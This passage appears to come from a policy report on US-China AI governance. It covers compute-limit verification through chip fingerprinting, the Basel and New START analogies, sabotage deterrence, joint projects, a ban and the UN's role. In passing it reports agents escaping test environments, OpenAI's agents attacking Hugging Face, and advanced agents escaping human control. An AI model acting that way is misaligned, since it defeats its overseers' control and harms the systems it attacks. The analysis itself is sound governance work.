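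Checking would be easier for the United States, because American researchers can download China's open-weight models and test them without asking permission. Chinese researchers would need an American company's help to examine a closed model as thoroughly.

Sharing a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen could be dangerous, because the test could reveal what someone would need to know to make one. The two sides could keep such questions secret and begin with dangers that are safer to discuss, such as agents that escape from their test environment. Sharing scores is also risky. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that closely matched states can become more reckless when they learn how close they are.

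Bank regulators have solved a similar problem. In the 1980s American officials wanted banks to hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, but feared that Japanese banks, which held less, would then take business from American ones. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard, and other countries had reason to fear that the two would apply it to any foreign bank that wanted to operate in New York or London. The Basel Accord followed in 1988 and required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Each country, including Japan, adopted the standard through its own rules rather than a treaty.

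The comparison fails for AI in three ways. Japanese banks badly wanted access to the American market, but the United States already keeps its best chips from Chinese developers, so it has less left to threaten them with. Regulators can also measure a bank's capital far better than anyone can measure a model's safety. And nobody worried that a Japanese lead in banking would turn into a decisive weapon. The standard had serious gaps even in banking. Before the 2008 crisis, banks that complied with it held large amounts of mortgage-backed securities that the rules wrongly treated as nearly safe.

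### Limits on training

A limit on the compute used to train a model would restrain the race directly, which shared tests would not do. Compute is easier to monitor than ideas, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. It is harder to know what the chips are being used for, since the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

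Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check:

1. Chips in large data centres occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data and settings.
3. Inspectors pick some chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. They repeat short pieces of the recorded training to see whether it produces weights with those fingerprints. If it doesn't, the chip was doing something else.
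5. Inspectors also track who buys new chips, so that nobody can build a secret data centre.

Random inspections can detect a forbidden training run even if they cover only a small share of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them for such a run. If inspectors examine 200 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 20,000 is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. The 20,000 chips would also need about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, if each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H200 might achieve in practice.

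Unregistered chips are a bigger problem, because no sample would include them. The 600,000 H200s that sat in Hong Kong in November could in principle do 10²⁶ operations in about five days, which is too fast for monthly inspections to interrupt. Inspectors would therefore need a reliable count of all the chips in a country, including those it makes itself. Export controls make this harder if they push China to build its own supply. Trump has said that if the United States won't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

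The most common objection is that inspections would expose commercial and military secrets. Shavit's scheme is meant to reduce this problem. The fingerprints don't reveal the weights, and the repeated training could take place in a facility both sides trust. But such a system isn't in use on a large scale, and each side would have to be sure the other hadn't tampered with the chips.

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals, shows that hostile states can accept close inspection. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Each could also watch the other by satellite. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States responded by withholding information of its own. The treaty expired in February 2026.

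Warheads have no civilian use, so inspectors only had to count them and their launchers. Chips do have civilian uses, so AI inspectors would have to monitor what they are used for from day to day. AI inspectors may also have to catch much smaller violations. A country that hid 50 extra warheads would have gained little, because its rival could still retaliate with hundreds. But if one secret training run could produce a decisive system, even a single violation might be too many. The people who most want a limit on training often believe that AI could be this decisive, and if they are right, the limit would need the strictest verification. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive even AGI, both countries could accept less reliable verification.

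### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of restraint that needs no treaty. Each state has little reason to make a bid for AI dominance because it knows its rivals would sabotage the project. The three writers call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

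A rival could begin by spying on an AI project and then secretly sabotage a training run. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the project's computers and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states make these steps clear to one another and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to kill many people or start a wider war.

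Katzke and Futerman describe this same mechanism as a cause of war. The two views differ on whether the threat would prevent the dangerous project or lead to an attack on it. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond to a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, when the dangerous project may look like any other large training run.

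Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that a country's spies correctly flag 90% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 ordinary projects. If the country attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit ordinary ones.

Supporters could reply that the first steps are mild, because a state that sabotages a harmless training run costs its rival money and may get better information before it does anything worse. Both countries might also accept inspections to avoid such attacks, and Hendrycks and colleagues favour inspections too. These replies are fairly good for quiet sabotage of a project in one place, but weaker once a state has hidden copies of its model elsewhere, because sabotaging a single data centre would no longer stop it. A government might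 also mistake an ordinary technical failure for sabotage and retaliate, which is another reason for an incident channel.

### A joint project or a ban

If the two countries built the most advanced AI together, neither would have to fear coming second. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single international institution do all the most advanced work while its member states forbid everyone else to do it. Gan's model supports part of this reasoning, because companies in the model that shared every discovery immediately slowed to the same pace as under a common rule, since none could gain a lead.

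A joint project would still need the same verification as a limit on training, because either partner could run a second project at home. Scientists from both countries would also learn from the work, so if the project broke up, each country would leave with nearly everything the other knew, and the two might then race with neither far ahead. To reduce this risk, the partners could keep the weights in one place and require both countries' consent to run the model, but the researchers would still keep the knowledge they had gained. A government that won't let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in overseas data centres is also very unlikely to give Chinese scientists access to its best models.

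A ban would require less cooperation, since the two countries would only have to avoid building something. It would also suit a government that considered any defeat ruinous, because neither side would win. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants such a ban, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

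The prohibition on research is the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but a few people can test a good idea in a small one. If better methods eventually made superintelligence possible on a few thousand chips, tracking large clusters would no longer be enough. The draft would limit training and research together, and early, so that methods have less chance to improve. This makes sense, but it would mean monitoring scientists as well as machines, possibly for decades, and giving up any benefits the forbidden systems might have brought.

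Some politicians support a ban anyway. Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for one in November after reading an essay by Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer. VOA reports that Wang had written that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence vastly more capable than people. He asked AI researchers to leave their "default path", but VOA doesn't report that he wanted a ban. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed one.

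### Does it take a disaster?

Chatham House doubts that better summits will lead the two countries to accept binding limits. It argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore, for example after AI failures freeze financial markets or an autonomous weapon provokes a deadly response. It cites as precedents the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on nuclear safety and openness, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter capital requirements for banks. Liao expects deadly mistakes by AI to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

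The 1963 hotline fits this pattern, since it followed the Cuban missile crisis. The 2026 incident channel fits it less well, because the two governments set it up without a catastrophe, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. KJZZ notes that Trump announced the guardrails while facing criticism over a growing number of US technology outages. Small incidents may therefore be enough to prompt small agreements. States have also sometimes acted early on larger matters. In 1967 they banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had stationed one there, but that was easier because neither superpower much wanted them.

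Waiting for a disaster to prompt a treaty is a poor plan, because the first one might be impossible to undo, or the two countries might blame each other for it. If a Chinese model caused the damage, American politicians might call for a faster race instead of a treaty. Chatham House itself warns that crises produce governance of some kind but not reliably good governance, and that much depends on what people have prepared beforehand. Inspectors would need years to learn how to check what chips are computing, so governments that want the option of a treaty after a crisis would have to fund that work now.

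### Other countries and the United Nations

A deal between the United States and China would leave out everyone else who bears the risk. It could also fail if developers moved to a third country. Other governments could help verify the deal in return for a say in it. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. Sales records from these countries would help inspectors count chips without relying on American or Chinese figures. A country that both sides trust could also host the facility where inspectors rerun parts of the training.

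These countries may not want to join in. Chatham House observes that many middle powers are counting on AI for economic growth, and that Britain, for one, explicitly puts innovation ahead of regulation. The US-China rivalry also draws in other states. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, mostly in the Global South, and that Chinese commentators presented this as a gain in the race with the United States.

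The United Nations can't force either country to accept a limit on AI, because both can veto Security Council decisions. It can more easily supply facts. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. If such a panel estimated how often advanced agents escape human control, governments that distrust both Washington and Beijing would have a source independent of both. The two countries could ignore the estimate, but they would find it harder to tell others that the danger was imaginary.
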